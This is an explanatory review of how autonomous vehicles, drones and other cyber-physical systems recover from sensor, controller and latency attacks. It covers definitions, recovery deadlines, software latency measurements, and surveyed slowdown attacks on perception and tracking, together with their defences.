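# Recovery and Continued Operation After Adversarial Attacks in Time-Critical Systems

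## What recovery after an attack means

In a cyber-physical system, computers read sensors and control actuators that act on the physical world. Examples include autonomous cars, drones, power grids and hospital syringe pumps. Attack recovery is the branch of their security that deals with what the system does after an attack has got past its defences and a detector has raised an alarm. It aims to return the car, aircraft or grid to a physical state in which it does no harm, even while some of its data may still be false. A car at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres every second, so it must act long before a human analyst could look at the logs.

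The subject draws on control engineering and computer security, which use words such as "recovery", "fault" and "safety" in different senses. These senses are easier to tell apart if the reader understands the basic loop of a time-critical system.

### How one false reading becomes a wrong steering command

Sensors take measurements, and an estimator uses them to estimate the system's state, meaning the physical quantities that describe it at a given moment, such as position, speed and heading. A controller compares the estimate with the intended state and computes a command. Actuators carry out the command, the state changes, and the loop starts again with new measurements. The stabilising loop of the drone autopilot PX4 runs 400 times a second, according to *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

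Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a separate survey with the same short title ("systematization of knowledge"), writes the loop in three lines:

```
x[k+1] = f(x[k], u[k], w[k])
y[k]   = h(x[k], v[k])
u[k]   = π(x̂[k], r[k])
```

Here x[k] is the true state at step k, u[k] the command and y[k] the measurement, while w[k] and v[k] are disturbances such as wind and sensor noise. The controller π uses the estimate x̂[k] and a reference r[k], such as the centre of the lane. Sensor attacks exploit the fact that the true state does not appear in the last line.

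A car 1.8 m wide is driving in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, with 85 cm of clearance on either side. An attacker shifts the position reading one metre to the right, so the lane-keeping controller steers left until the reading returns to zero. The car is then one metre left of centre, with its left wheels 15 cm over the line. In general, a constant bias b in the reading displaces the car by −b. The steering works correctly, the software runs without error, and the log records the car as centred.

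Real cars combine several sources of position, which weakens the effect. If the false source carries 30% of the weight in a simple average and the other sources are accurate, the same attack moves the car 30 cm and it stays in its lane. Zhang, Luo and colleagues surveyed the literature and found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against a system that combines sensors. Published success against a single sensor is therefore weak evidence of danger to a whole car. However, combining sensors does not always prevent an attack from working. The survey also covers work by Shen and colleagues, who falsified GPS at moments when it could outweigh the more reliable sources and shifted the combined position estimate far enough to take a car off the road.

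Errors can also grow as they pass through the software. In a self-driving car, the estimate passes through modules that detect objects, track them, predict their motion and plan a path. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack that inserts a fake vehicle into the data from a lidar, the sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The fake vehicle must appear very near the car to cause hard braking directly, and placing one within 5 m is difficult against modern sensors. Inserting a moving one at medium range is easier. The prediction module then extrapolates its path into a close conflict with the car, and the planner brakes hard to avoid a collision.

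### What attackers corrupt

*Online Attack Recovery in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Burbano, Garg and colleagues) sorts attacks by whether they compromise a sensor, controller or actuator. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the main survey of the field, adds the communication channels between these devices. For cars, it helps to list learned perception separately, because in a perception attack the camera may work correctly while the model that interprets its images misreads the scene.

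| Part corrupted | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The measurement no longer matches the world | False GPS signals steer a yacht off course |
| Learned perception | The model misreads a scene that the sensor has captured | A printed patch hides an obstacle from a camera-based detector |
| Controller | Good input leads to a harmful command | The Stuxnet worm reprogrammed industrial controllers at Iranian nuclear facilities |
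| Actuator | The machine does something other than the command | An attacker takes over a car's brakes |
| Communication | Messages are false, late or missing | False steering or braking messages enter a car's internal network |

Attacks can also be sorted by effect. Availability attacks stop data or commands from arriving, and integrity attacks change them. Burbano and colleagues treat stealthy attacks as a kind of integrity attack in which the attacker knows how the detector works and does as much damage as possible without raising an alarm. Bulusu gives timing its own category, which makes sense because even an accurate position is 6 m out of date at 30 m/s if it arrives 200 milliseconds late.

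Lu and colleagues also classify attacks by purpose. Some attacks aim to cause physical harm, while others target confidential data or people's privacy, or prepare for a later attack. Recovery research deals almost entirely with attacks on safety.

How a system can recover depends on which components the attacker has compromised. If only a car's sensors are compromised, for example, the brakes and steering still work, and the problem is to find out where the car is. If the actuators are compromised, knowing the car's exact position may be of little help. The literature deals mostly with sensor attacks. Of the 14 recovery papers in a table compiled by Burbano and colleagues, 8 deal with attacks on sensors, 6 with attacks on controllers and 2 with attacks on actuators (one paper covers all three). *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Burbano and colleagues, 2024)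 explicitly makes the usual assumption that the actuators carry out the recovery commands correctly and the attacker has not touched the recovery controller.

### How an attack differs from a fault

Bulusu defines a fault as a deviation in a signal, an error as the resulting deviation in the estimated state, and a failure as a violation of a safety or mission requirement caused by errors. In the lane example, the one-metre bias is the fault, the false position estimate is the error, and crossing the line is the failure. On this account, an attack is a fault that somebody causes on purpose. It can lead to failure through the same chain as a broken sensor, but attacks need separate treatment because an intelligent attacker breaks the statistical assumptions that ordinary protection relies on.

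The first assumption an attack breaks is that components fail independently. If each of two position sensors fails at random about once in 10,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in 100 million, which a designer may reasonably neglect. But an attacker who can corrupt both sensors will do so, and that figure no longer applies. Lu and colleagues report a trend towards compromising several sensors at once to get round defences. The survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues includes a physical object shaped so that camera and lidar both miss it at the same time. Identical spares are a poor remedy because the method that defeats one also defeats the others.

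An attacker also chooses when to strike, whereas random faults occur at random moments, most of which are harmless. A sideways drift that would pass unnoticed on an empty road can kill on a bend with an oncoming lorry.

Attackers also respond to the defence. They can shape a false signal to look like ordinary sensor noise, so that a detector built on noise statistics accepts it. They can also move from one sensor to another. Lu and colleagues describe "switching" attacks in which, for example, one sensor gives false data from second 1 to second 3 and another from second 3 to second 5. A system that has just excluded the first sensor and come to depend on the second is then worse off than before. Unlike a broken sensor, which usually stays broken, an attacked one may give good readings for a minute and then go wrong again. The attack may well continue during recovery.

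Attackers still have limits. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that most published sensor attacks struggle with precision (causing the intended error and no other) and continuity (keeping it up from one frame to the next). In one study they cite, sustaining a false prediction over six frames was much harder than producing it in one. A designer who assumes an attacker without limits may build a machine that stops at every small irregularity in the data. Treating attacks as noise seems a worse mistake, because it leaves a weakness that an attacker can look for.

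### The definition and its target

Lu and colleagues give a definition of recovery that most of the later discussion can build on. The state space S is the set of all physical states the system could be in, and s_t is the state at time t. A predicate P is a condition that each state either meets or fails, and a target state is one that meets P. Recovery is an online procedure that starts at some time t₁, when the state does not meet P, and is meant to bring the system to a target state at a later time t₂. The definition can also require the procedure to keep P true until some time t₃ after that.

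Their example is a car with three state variables: position along the road from −100 to 100 m, position across it from −10 to 10 m, and speed from 0 to 20 m/s. The shoulder is the strip between 9 and 10 m across. "Parked on the shoulder" becomes

```
P:  s_t ∈ [−100, 100] × [9, 10] × {0}
```

A car at (−40, 5, 15) fails the condition. At (60, 9.5, 3), it has reached the shoulder but is still rolling, so it also fails. At (60, 9.5, 0), it has stopped on the shoulder, so the recovery has succeeded. For a power grid, P might instead require every output voltage to lie within a safe range, a condition the grid can meet while it keeps running.

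The definition covers only physical states. Restoring the values in a computer's memory is a separate task, which Kong and Wang call cyber recovery in *Attack Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems*. For example, a clean restart of the software in the car over the centre line may remove the attacker but leave the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

The bare definition places no condition on the states the system passes through between t₁ and t₂, and it sets no time limit. Kong and Wang address the first gap by dividing the state space into three sets. On a two-lane road, the unsafe set is the opposite lane, which the car must never enter. The target set is the shoulder. They call the car's own lane the contingent set, meaning states in which the car may stay as long as there is no attack, but not when its sensors are compromised.

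The contingent set shows why a car that is still in its lane when the alarm comes may not be safe to carry on as before. Kong and Wang argue that the lane was safe only for a car that could detect obstacles in it, so once the attack has removed that ability, the same position at the same speed is a hazard. This argument is strong for an attack on forward perception but weaker for, say, a false reading from one of four wheel-speed sensors, because the car can still see the road well enough. How far a car may remain in its lane therefore depends on which sensors are left.

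Lu and colleagues state the stricter version mathematically in describing a recovery controller by Zhang and colleagues (2020). Every state in the recovery window must lie in the safe set, and the last must also lie in the target set. *Cyber-physical system recovery from sensor attacks* (2025), a set of CySER seminar slides, adds that "Untimely recovery is just as no recovery". The detection delay, the interval between the start of the attack and the alarm, uses up part of the available time before recovery starts.

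### Robustness, fault tolerance, incident response and resilience

Several neighbouring terms describe things a machine or its owner might do about the same false GPS reading.

Robustness is the ability to tolerate a disturbance without changing anything. A lane-keeping controller that holds the car in its lane despite position errors of up to 30 cm is robust to errors of that size. It has no target set to return to, because errors within that limit never push the car out of the acceptable region. Its behavior under larger errors is not guaranteed.

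A fault-tolerant car keeps providing a function after a component fails, typically by using a spare. Fault tolerance overlaps with recovery, and the distinction depends on whether anything is allowed to go wrong between the failure and the return to normal operation. In *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2015) proposed "bounded-time recovery" for systems that need strict timing in normal operation but can tolerate a short outage in an emergency, such as an attack. They present it as a new approach to fault tolerance, but in the terms used here it is close to recovery, because it accepts a disturbance and limits how long it lasts.

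Ordinary security incident response comes later and takes longer. Analysts collect logs, find the cause, close the vulnerability and rebuild the affected computers, which takes hours or even days according to Burbano and colleagues. They consider this work necessary after an attack on a car too, but the car has to respond before it is finished, so they call the machine's own immediate response "online" recovery.

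Li, Wang and Zhang write in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* that the common practice on detecting a violation is to crash the program. This is sensible for a program that guards a database, since a stopped program leaks nothing, but crashing a program that steers a car takes away the steering. Their system, Gecko, is a form of cyber recovery that serves the physical process by restoring execution in time.

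Resilience is the broadest of these terms. Gomez-Cabrera, Escamilla-Ambrosio and Al Faruque (2025), in *A Review of Resilience Enhancement Techniques for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use it to cover anomaly detection, attack mitigation, fault recovery and system reconfiguration. *A survey on cyber resilience approaches for cyber physical system* starts from the view that nobody can prevent or mitigate every risk, which sets resilience apart from traditional risk management. Bulusu also asks that operators be able to find out why a failure happened. Recovery is only one part of resilience. A system can recover from the same attack repeatedly and still be poor at the other parts if nobody learns how the attacker gets in.

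### Shallow and deep recovery

Lu and colleagues call recovery deep if the system has a controller that exists only for recovery. They call it shallow if the usual controller stays in charge and another module repairs its input.

They illustrate shallow recovery with a car on a straight road. Its four wheels should turn at about the same speed, so a neural network compares the four readings and rates how suspicious each one is. Suppose three sensors read 20 m/s and the fourth, under attack, reads 28 m/s. A plain average gives 22 m/s. If the recovery module cuts the suspicious sensor's weight to zero, the average returns to 20 m/s. If it cuts the weight to a tenth of the others', the average is about 20.3 m/s. The attack then still has a small effect, but the system keeps some data from a sensor that may have been flagged wrongly. A virtual sensor, a software prediction that stands in for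 a distrusted sensor, is usually shallow in the same way.

In deep recovery, the system responds to an alarm by switching to a recovery controller with its own goal, such as getting a car to the shoulder of the road. The best-known pattern is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple verified controller takes over from a complex unverified one.

Shallow recovery gives the ordinary controller a repaired estimate of where the car is, but that controller is still designed to complete the trip and has no provision for pulling over. Kong and Wang similarly criticize shallow methods for mainly estimating the state and being unable to manage the recovery process. However, shallow methods are simple to add and take little computing power, and they may be enough when the goal is only to return to the planned path. The boundary between shallow and deep methods is also not sharp. Lu and colleagues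 classify as deep a method in which a learned policy runs alongside a quadcopter's normal controllers and adjusts their commands, although the normal controllers never hand over control.

### Reactive and proactive defence

Recovery as defined above starts after the alarm, which makes it reactive. Burbano and colleagues contrast this with proactive defences, which are active whether or not there is an attack. The same mechanism can serve in either role. For example, restarting a controller is proactive if it happens on a fixed schedule, to flush any malicious code from its memory, and reactive if it happens when a detector raises an alarm.

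A reactive defence can respond only to attacks its detector catches, and if detection is late, there may be no time left to act. Stealthy attacks by definition raise no alarm, so they trigger no recovery. Papers that claim to deal with them prove only that an attacker who stays below the alarm threshold cannot do serious damage. That result is worthwhile, but it concerns the detector's threshold and the physics of the machine rather than recovery.

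Proactive defences don't depend on detecting an attack, but they constrain the vehicle on every trip. A permanent limit on how sharply the steering can turn restrains an attacker, but also restrains the car when it has to swerve round a child. Of the 14 papers in Burbano and colleagues' table, 11 use a reactive method and 4 a proactive one, with one in both groups. Only 3 of the 11 clearly discuss the effects of a false alarm, and only 1 of the 4 deals with the loss of performance when there is no attack. Attacks on any one vehicle will presumably be rare, so most of the false alarms and lost performance will occur on ordinary journeys.

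### Safety and liveness

Safety and liveness are computer science terms that Burbano and colleagues use in a physical sense. Safety means preventing accidents and physical damage. Liveness means that the system completes its mission, perhaps late or less smoothly than planned. Neither implies the other. A car can follow its intended route to its destination but hit a pedestrian on the way, which achieves liveness without safety. A car that never leaves the garage is safe but doesn't complete its mission.

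In the same table, eight of the 14 papers aim at safety and six at liveness. Only one, the 2020 recovery controller by Zhang and colleagues, aims at both, and one paper's aim is unclear. The aim largely follows the choice of method. All four papers that use virtual sensors aim at liveness, and four of the five that use the Simplex architecture aim at safety.

Burbano and colleagues argue that recovery should secure both safety and the original mission. By contrast, Zhang, Burbano and colleagues (2024) aim to preserve safety under attack rather than just fulfil the original mission, because a recovery that causes a collision does as much damage as the attack. The two papers share authors, and their positions are closer than they appear, because the first relies on a controller that steers the system to a target set while avoiding an unsafe set. If the target set is the original destination,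 reaching it achieves both safety and the mission.

If the car can still reach its destination safely on the data it has left, stopping is a needless loss. If it can't, safety and liveness conflict. Zhang, Burbano and colleagues are then more convincing in putting safety first, at least for cars, because an accident, unlike a missed appointment, is usually permanent. A sensible way to combine the positions is to require every plan to be safe and use liveness to choose among the safe plans. This rule is harder to apply where there is no safe way to stop. An aircraft has to keep flying to be safe, and a hospital's power supply has to keep running, so for those systems the definition of safety should include part of the mission.

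### Three hard cases

Suppose a car detects an attack on its cameras and brakes to a halt in a live motorway lane. Whether it has recovered depends on the definition of P. It has recovered if P only requires zero speed, but not if P is Lu and colleagues' shoulder condition, because its lateral position of 2 m is outside the strip from 9 to 10 m. The shoulder condition gives the better answer. Zhang, Burbano and colleagues prefer the shoulder to the lane because, in the road scene they use, another car is following the attacked one.

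The state in the example consists of the car's own position and speed, which don't change after it stops, but the danger does. A lorry 100 m behind, travelling at 25 m/s, will reach the car in four seconds. A predicate that mentions only the car cannot express this, so a usable target condition has to include the surroundings, which the car must then perceive with whatever sensors are still trusted. The formal term in vehicle regulation for an acceptable stopped state is the minimal risk condition, and its requirements for where the car stops matter a great deal.

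In the second case the car drifts into the oncoming lane, misses another vehicle by half a metre, swings back and delivers its passenger on time, so liveness holds. The drive also counts as a success under the bare definition, since P was false at t₁ and true at t₂. If P meant "at the destination", any uneventful trip would count too. Under Kong and Wang's unsafe set for their two-lane road, the recovery correctly counts as a failure because the car entered the opposite lane, whatever happened afterwards. If the designer had defined the unsafe set more narrowly, as contact with another vehicle, the same drive would have passed, and a lucky near miss would have been recorded as good engineering. For an honest evaluation, the unsafe set needs to include a margin around the actual collision, and the designer has to fix that margin before the test.

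The third is a drone whose GPS an attacker has falsified. It abandons its delivery and lands gently in the wrong field. If the field is empty, safety holds but liveness does not. The drone has still recovered under a target such as "on the ground, motionless, away from people". But if the attacker is waiting in that field, an equally gentle landing achieves the attack's purpose. Burbano and colleagues mention forcing a drone down in an adversary's zone as one aim of a GPS attack. Under a target condition that ignores the attacker's aims, a successful attack can therefore count as a recovery.

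The drone's position estimate may place it over the approved landing site, so that P holds by its own figures, when it is actually at a field two kilometres away. The definition concerns the physical state, so a system can report a recovery it has not achieved, and only information independent of the attacked sensor can expose the mistake. Cardenas (2024) proposes that a drone assess the risk of landing at possible locations and predict several candidate zones from its camera views, with a stated reason for each. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) likewise calls for fail-safe conditions that adapt to unpredicted situations. Lu and colleagues report a more speculative idea, in which the system infers the attacker's goal from how the attack pushes it and treats that place as a danger zone. This would suit the case of the occupied field well, but the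 work they describe only infers the goal and offers no recovery method.

### A small field

Lu and colleagues searched control, real-time and embedded-systems venues from 2014 to 2023 and found 30 papers: 16 on shallow recovery, 12 on deep recovery and 2 on supporting questions. (One sentence of the survey gives 11 deep-recovery papers, but its total and tables use 12.) They consider this a relatively small number for a survey and a sign that the field is new.

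The true number was somewhat higher. Burbano and colleagues, who also looked at security venues, listed 14 papers published between 2011 and 2022. Their list has one paper by 2011, two by 2013, and at least two a year from 2017. Judging by authors and subjects, the two lists share only four papers, so together they contain about 40. Even 40 is few compared with the work on detection. Zhang, Burbano and colleagues point to a 2021 survey of drone security in which 2 of 131 citations concerned the response to an attack, and both were about fitting parachutes.

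Later surveys count different things, so they do not extend the figure directly. The 2025 survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviews 121 papers on attacks and defences and sorts the defences into seven classes. Recovery falls under defences in the control software, a class that also includes monitoring and test generation and for which the survey cites six papers. New work on recovery continues to appear and has begun to address attacks on targets other than sensors. *Chameleon* (2026), for instance, uses machine-learned surrogates to recover from memory corruption, where the attacker alters the contents of a running program's memory.

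## How much time there is to recover

To recover in time, a system must complete five steps before the attack causes harm. First, it must detect the attack, and the time from the attack's start to this point is the detection delay. It then diagnoses which data are false and since when. Next, it computes a response from the data that still appear reliable. Its commands take time to reach the brakes or steering and build up force there, which is the actuation time. Finally, the machine manoeuvres back to an acceptable state.

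Published experiments rarely measure all five. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, assume that a detector reports both the attack and when it began, which sets the diagnosis time to zero. They suggest finding the start of the attack by looking for a break in the series of differences between measured and expected values, but they don't test how long this takes or how often it gives the wrong time.

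### A car drifting towards the lane line

The figures in this example are illustrative. The car from the earlier lane example is in the middle of its 3.5 m lane, with 0.85 m between its side and the line. It is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a false reading leaves it pointing 2 degrees off the lane's direction. Computing and actuation together take 0.15 s, and the steering can then push the car back with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s².

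```
drift speed              20 × sin 2°                  = 0.70 m/s
time to the line         0.85 / 0.70                  = 1.22 s
distance to stop drift   0.70² / (2 × 2)              = 0.12 m
longest detection delay  (0.85 − 0.12) / 0.70 − 0.15  = 0.89 s
```

The correction lasts 0.35 s but uses only 0.17 s of the available time. The car's sideways motion slows throughout the correction, so the car drifts half as far as it otherwise would have. Subtracting every duration in full from 1.22 s would give a limit of 0.72 s, which is stricter than necessary.

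The next table varies speed and margin and keeps the other assumptions the same. The middle margin is for a lorry 2.55 m wide in the same lane, and the smallest is for a car driving well off centre.

| Speed | Drift | Longest delay, 0.85 m margin | 0.475 m margin | 0.25 m margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.35 m/s | 2.20 s | 1.12 s | 0.48 s |
| 20 m/s | 0.70 m/s | 0.89 s | 0.36 s | 0.03 s |
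| 30 m/s | 1.05 m/s | 0.40 s | 0.04 s | none |

Doubling the speed more than halves the tolerable delay, since the distance needed to stop the drift grows with the square of the speed. At 30 m/s that distance is 0.27 m, so a car with a margin of 0.25 m would cross the line even if the alarm came instantly. Only driving slower or closer to the center of the lane could have protected it.

The attacker also chooses the size of the error. A heading error of 4 degrees at 20 m/s cuts the tolerable delay for the centred car from 0.89 s to 0.11 s. Larger errors are usually easier to detect, however, so a detector may be good enough if it is fast against large errors and slower against small ones. A single average detection delay is not enough to judge this.

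The example overstates the tolerable delay. It allows no time for diagnosis, and any time spent on that must be subtracted from the delay. It also ignores the car's length. If the car is 4.6 m long, turning it by 2 degrees brings its front corner about 8 cm closer to the line, which lowers the limit from 0.89 s to about 0.78 s. Braking would help little, because the speed hardly changes in so short a time.

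### The recovery deadline and other time limits

The recovery deadline is the time, counted from the alarm, by which the system must be back in the target set. If the alarm comes half a second into the drift, the car has 0.72 s left before it reaches the line. The deadline depends on where the car is and how it is moving when the alarm comes, so the system has to compute it at that moment.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses a different quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Engineers set it in advance for a given hazard, and detection and reaction must both fit within it. If we treat the attack as the fault, the interval in the lane example is 1.22 s. An engineer who confuses the two quantities and allows 1.22 s from the alarm has failed to subtract the detection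 delay. The standard deals with malfunctions, so an interval derived from the ways a sensor normally fails may also be too long when an attacker picks the most harmful false value.

In real-time computing, a deadline usually means the time by which one task must finish. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes a configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving stack, in which localisation has a 20 ms deadline, one timer starts perception every 100 ms and another starts control every 30 ms. A detection that arrives just after the perception timer fires can wait almost 100 ms, and the resulting plan can wait almost another 30 ms for the control timer. At 20 m/s, the car can travel almost 2.6 m during those two waits, although no task has missed its deadline. Yano and Azumi conclude that correct timing is a property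 of the whole chain from sensor to actuator.

They also list the age of the data and the time gap between sensors as separate requirements. If the lidar data are 100 ms older than the camera image, a car at 20 m/s receives two positions for the same parked lorry, 2 m apart, so delay can make the data wrong as well as late. Zhang, Luo and colleagues report in their survey that BEVFusion, a widely used model for combining data from the two sensors, is particularly sensitive to late lidar data.

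Average latency is a poor guide to any of these limits. A pipeline that processes 10 frames a second and is late on one frame in a thousand will be late about every 100 seconds, but its average latency will barely change. Yano and Azumi point out that execution time depends strongly on the number of objects, the density of the lidar data and the processor's other work. A fixed worst-case bound is therefore far too pessimistic, while the longest time measured in tests, even with a margin added, may be too short. They favour models that give the probability of exceeding a given time. Those probabilities hold for ordinary variation, but an attacker who can choose the scene or the input can cause long execution times far more often than the models predict.

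Results can still occasionally arrive late, so Yano and Azumi want the system to recognise while a task is running that it is about to miss its deadline. The system then triggers an emergency manoeuvre, which needs guaranteed computing time because the overload that made the manoeuvre necessary could also delay it.

### Computing a deadline during an attack

The method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues finds the recovery deadline by projecting the machine's possible states forward.

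1. The program takes the last recorded state from before the attack, along with the commands that the controller has issued since.
2. It runs those commands through a linear model of the machine. Each step of the model may be wrong by up to a fixed amount ε, so the result is a range of states the machine could now be in.
3. It moves the whole range forward by one control step. Future commands are still unknown, so it fills them in with zeros or repeats the present command.
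4. It checks whether any part of the new range lies in the unsafe set. If none does, it goes back to step 3.
5. When the range first touches the unsafe set, the program takes the previous step as the deadline.

If the range touches the unsafe set immediately, the deadline is now and the recovery fails. If the range stays clear of the unsafe set for a preset maximum number of steps, the program uses that maximum as the deadline.

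Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the method on five simulated systems, each under three attacks that added a false offset to the data, delayed it, or replayed old data. The first system is a vehicle that turns by running the wheels on its two sides at different speeds, and the difference must stay within 2.75 m/s. When the alarm comes under the delay attack, the program estimates a difference of about 2.31 m/s and calculates a deadline of four 20 ms steps. The ranges in the table cover all three attacks.

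| Simulated system | Detection delay | Deadline after the alarm | Time to compute the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning vehicle | 1.6 s | 0.06–0.10 s | 0.7–0.9 ms |
| Electrical circuit | 1.3 s | 0.16–0.36 s | 1.1–2.5 ms |
| Motor position | 4 s | 1.1–2.0 s | 1.8–3.8 ms |
| Aircraft pitch | 1.46 s | 0.34–0.42 s | 2.7–4.2 ms |
| Quadrotor | 1.1 s | 0.28–0.40 s | 6.1–11.0 ms |

The recoveries succeeded in all 15 cases, with the computing time included. Computing was a small part of the problem, at most 11 ms, whereas the detection delay was longer than the deadline in every row. The experimenters chose those delays themselves, so the table can't tell us how fast real detectors are. But it does suggest that a faster detector would gain far more time than a faster recovery algorithm, at least for systems this small. (The computing time grows with the size of the model: a heating model with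 45 variables took 106 ms.)

The deadlines also depend on the commands filled in at step 3. In the turning-vehicle model, a command of zero lets the speed difference die away, so the range would never reach the unsafe set. The very short deadlines for that vehicle presumably come from repeating the present command, and so measure how soon the vehicle becomes unsafe if that command doesn't change.

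That is not quite the same as the time by which it must have recovered. A car that stops drifting 20 cm short of the line is out of immediate danger, even if it takes another two seconds to return to the middle of the lane. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use one number for both, and their controller separately checks that every state on the way is safe. Using one number keeps the calculation simple but can rule out recoveries that would have worked.

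### Why a cautious projection can leave too little time

The range of possible states grows with each step, because the model's errors add up:

```
error after k steps ≤ ε × (1 + |A| + |A|² + … + |A|^(k−1))
```

Here |A| measures how much the model can magnify an existing error in one step. After 50 steps, the bound is 50ε if |A| is 1 and about 1,160ε if |A| is 1.1. The count k starts at the last trusted state, so it includes the detection delay. A late alarm therefore shortens the deadline both by using up time and by widening the range from which the projection starts.

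The lane example shows how this can prevent recovery. Suppose the alarm comes 0.5 s after the attack begins, the program works in steps of 0.1 s, and the car drifts 7 cm in each step. With a perfect model, the program computes a deadline 0.7 s after the alarm. The car needs 0.15 s to respond and 0.35 s to stop drifting, a total of 0.5 s, so it can recover in time.

Now suppose the model may be wrong by 2 cm per step. The outer edge of the range then moves 9 cm per step and reaches the line sooner, which cuts the deadline to 0.4 s. No plan can meet that deadline, so the program reports that recovery is impossible. Yet the real car, responding as before, would have stopped drifting about 27 cm from the line. Even if it had been drifting at the outer edge of the range, at 0.9 m/s, it would have stopped about 6 cm from the line.

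This problem hardly arose in the turning-vehicle experiment, because the model was so accurate that the estimated range was about a millionth of a metre per second wide. Real cars face wind, worn tyres and wet roads, and Zhang, Burbano and colleagues object that such disturbances may have no fixed upper limit. A designer then has to choose either a large ε, which gives deadlines too short to meet, or a small one, which real disturbances will sometimes exceed, invalidating the guarantee.

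Their alternative is to drop the calculated deadline and steer to the target set as fast as possible, with the highest probability of ending up inside it. The method still stops after a preset time, but it always produces a plan. For a car, this seems the better choice when the strict method finds no plan, since doing nothing leaves the car drifting. However, the plan's success is only probable, not guaranteed, and the estimated probability is only as good as the assumed distribution of the disturbances. A projected deadline is still useful as a warning of how urgent the situation is.

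### How fast current driving software responds

The lane example allowed 0.15 s for computing and actuation. Whether that is realistic depends mainly on end-to-end latency. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines this as the total delay from sensor input to actuator output.

*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports an average of 522 ms from perception to decision on a full-size automated vehicle running Autoware. Passing messages between programs took 369 ms of that, or 71%. The replacement middleware, which lets programs share memory and overwrites old frames, cut the average to 290 ms, which shortens stopping distance by 4.14 m at 64 km/h. If the drifting car needed a full pass through the original software, its longest tolerable detection delay would fall from 0.89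 s to about 0.52 s, even before allowing for actuation. With the faster version, it would be about 0.75 s.

Other measured times are much shorter because they cover less of the processing. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports that a simulated version of Autoware took at most 100 ms from the lidar sensors to the collision estimator under the default scheduler, and under 25 ms after the researchers changed how the scheduler sets priorities. *ADPerf* (2025) reports an average of 128 ms in a simulator for Autoware's 3D obstacle detection alone, with 6.8% of lidar frames dropped. Detection took longer with more objects in both Autoware and Apollo, Baidu's driving stack.

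These results suggest that 0.15 s is achievable for a short, dedicated recovery path but optimistic for one that has to wait for the whole stack. They all come from open-source software and provide little evidence about commercial robotaxis. Most are also averages, so the slowest responses took longer.

Handing control to a remote driver is no quicker. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports an average latency of about 500 ms over commercial 4G and 5G networks, and the driver's reaction time adds to that.

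### Attacks that slow the software down

If a car's perception system takes longer to process more objects, an attacker can slow it by filling its camera images with objects that don't exist. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) surveys these latency attacks. Early ones targeted non-maximum suppression, the step in which an object detector discards overlapping boxes drawn around the same object. The altered images in *Overload* (2023) made one detector on a small Nvidia computer take, on average, 13 times its normal time of about 16 ms.

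SlowTrack, published in 2024, moved the attack to the tracker, the software that follows each object from frame to frame. A tracker compares the boxes in each new frame with the objects it already follows, and it remembers lost objects for a while in case they reappear. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two pedestrians in view, where the tracker makes 2 × 2 = 4 comparisons per frame. An attacker who adds five phantom boxes per frame, each remembered for four frames, can build up 20 phantom objects and force 20 × 5 = 100 comparisons. Limiting the number of boxes per frame doesn't stop this, because the phantoms accumulate over time.

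According to the survey, *SlowTrack* reported that its attack slowed tracking by a factor of 454 and the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28. In a simulator running Apollo, the car crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. In the *TrackShield* experiments, which used a newer embedded computer, the effect was smaller but still serious. Tracking time rose from 3.3 to 140 ms, and the whole pipeline took about 4.5 times as long. In one of seven video sequences, the attack barely worked.

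Later results are mixed. Some newer detectors don't need non-maximum suppression, and *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this removes the weakness. The detectors kept their normal speed, but the trackers that use their output slowed down. When the attack changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255, a common limit in this research, detection and tracking with ByteTrack, a popular tracker, took 9 to 47% longer but never exceeded 33 ms per frame. At 32 steps, the worst combination took 13.5 times as long and was late on every frame.

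The survey describes a re-evaluation by Monteuuis and colleagues, who tested four published attacks on non-maximum suppression across 15 detection models. The attacks didn't transfer between model versions or sizes, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model the car uses. The researchers also calculated that, when suppression runs on a graphics processor, the attacks could not produce enough boxes to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 ms.

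SlowTrack and TrackFlood also require the attacker to alter the digital image between camera and detector, and someone who can do that could attack the car in many other ways. SlowPerception is more worrying because it creates the phantom objects with a projector. The survey gives its average delay as 2.5 s, twice as long as the drifting car takes to reach the line, and its collision rate in a simulator as 97%. On balance, slowdowns of a few tens of milliseconds matter little to a car with time to spare. A physical attack that adds seconds would leave no time for recovery, but there is still little evidence for such attacks.

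### Defences against slowdown

One defence is to train the detector on attacked images so that it produces fewer phantom boxes, as in *Can't Slow me Down* (2024). Another is to limit the tracker's work directly. TrackShield sets a fixed limit on how many boxes and tracked objects can enter each round of comparison, based on what is normal in that scene. If the tracker's workload looks abnormal, TrackShield also limits how many new objects the tracker may add, and if the abnormal workload persists, it deletes recent, poorly confirmed objects.

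These measures cut tracking time under attack from 140 to 6.3 ms and reduced the share of frames that took longer than 50 ms from 100% to 0.7%. At 20 frames a second, a frame is still late about every seven seconds, whereas the same computer had no late frames without an attack.

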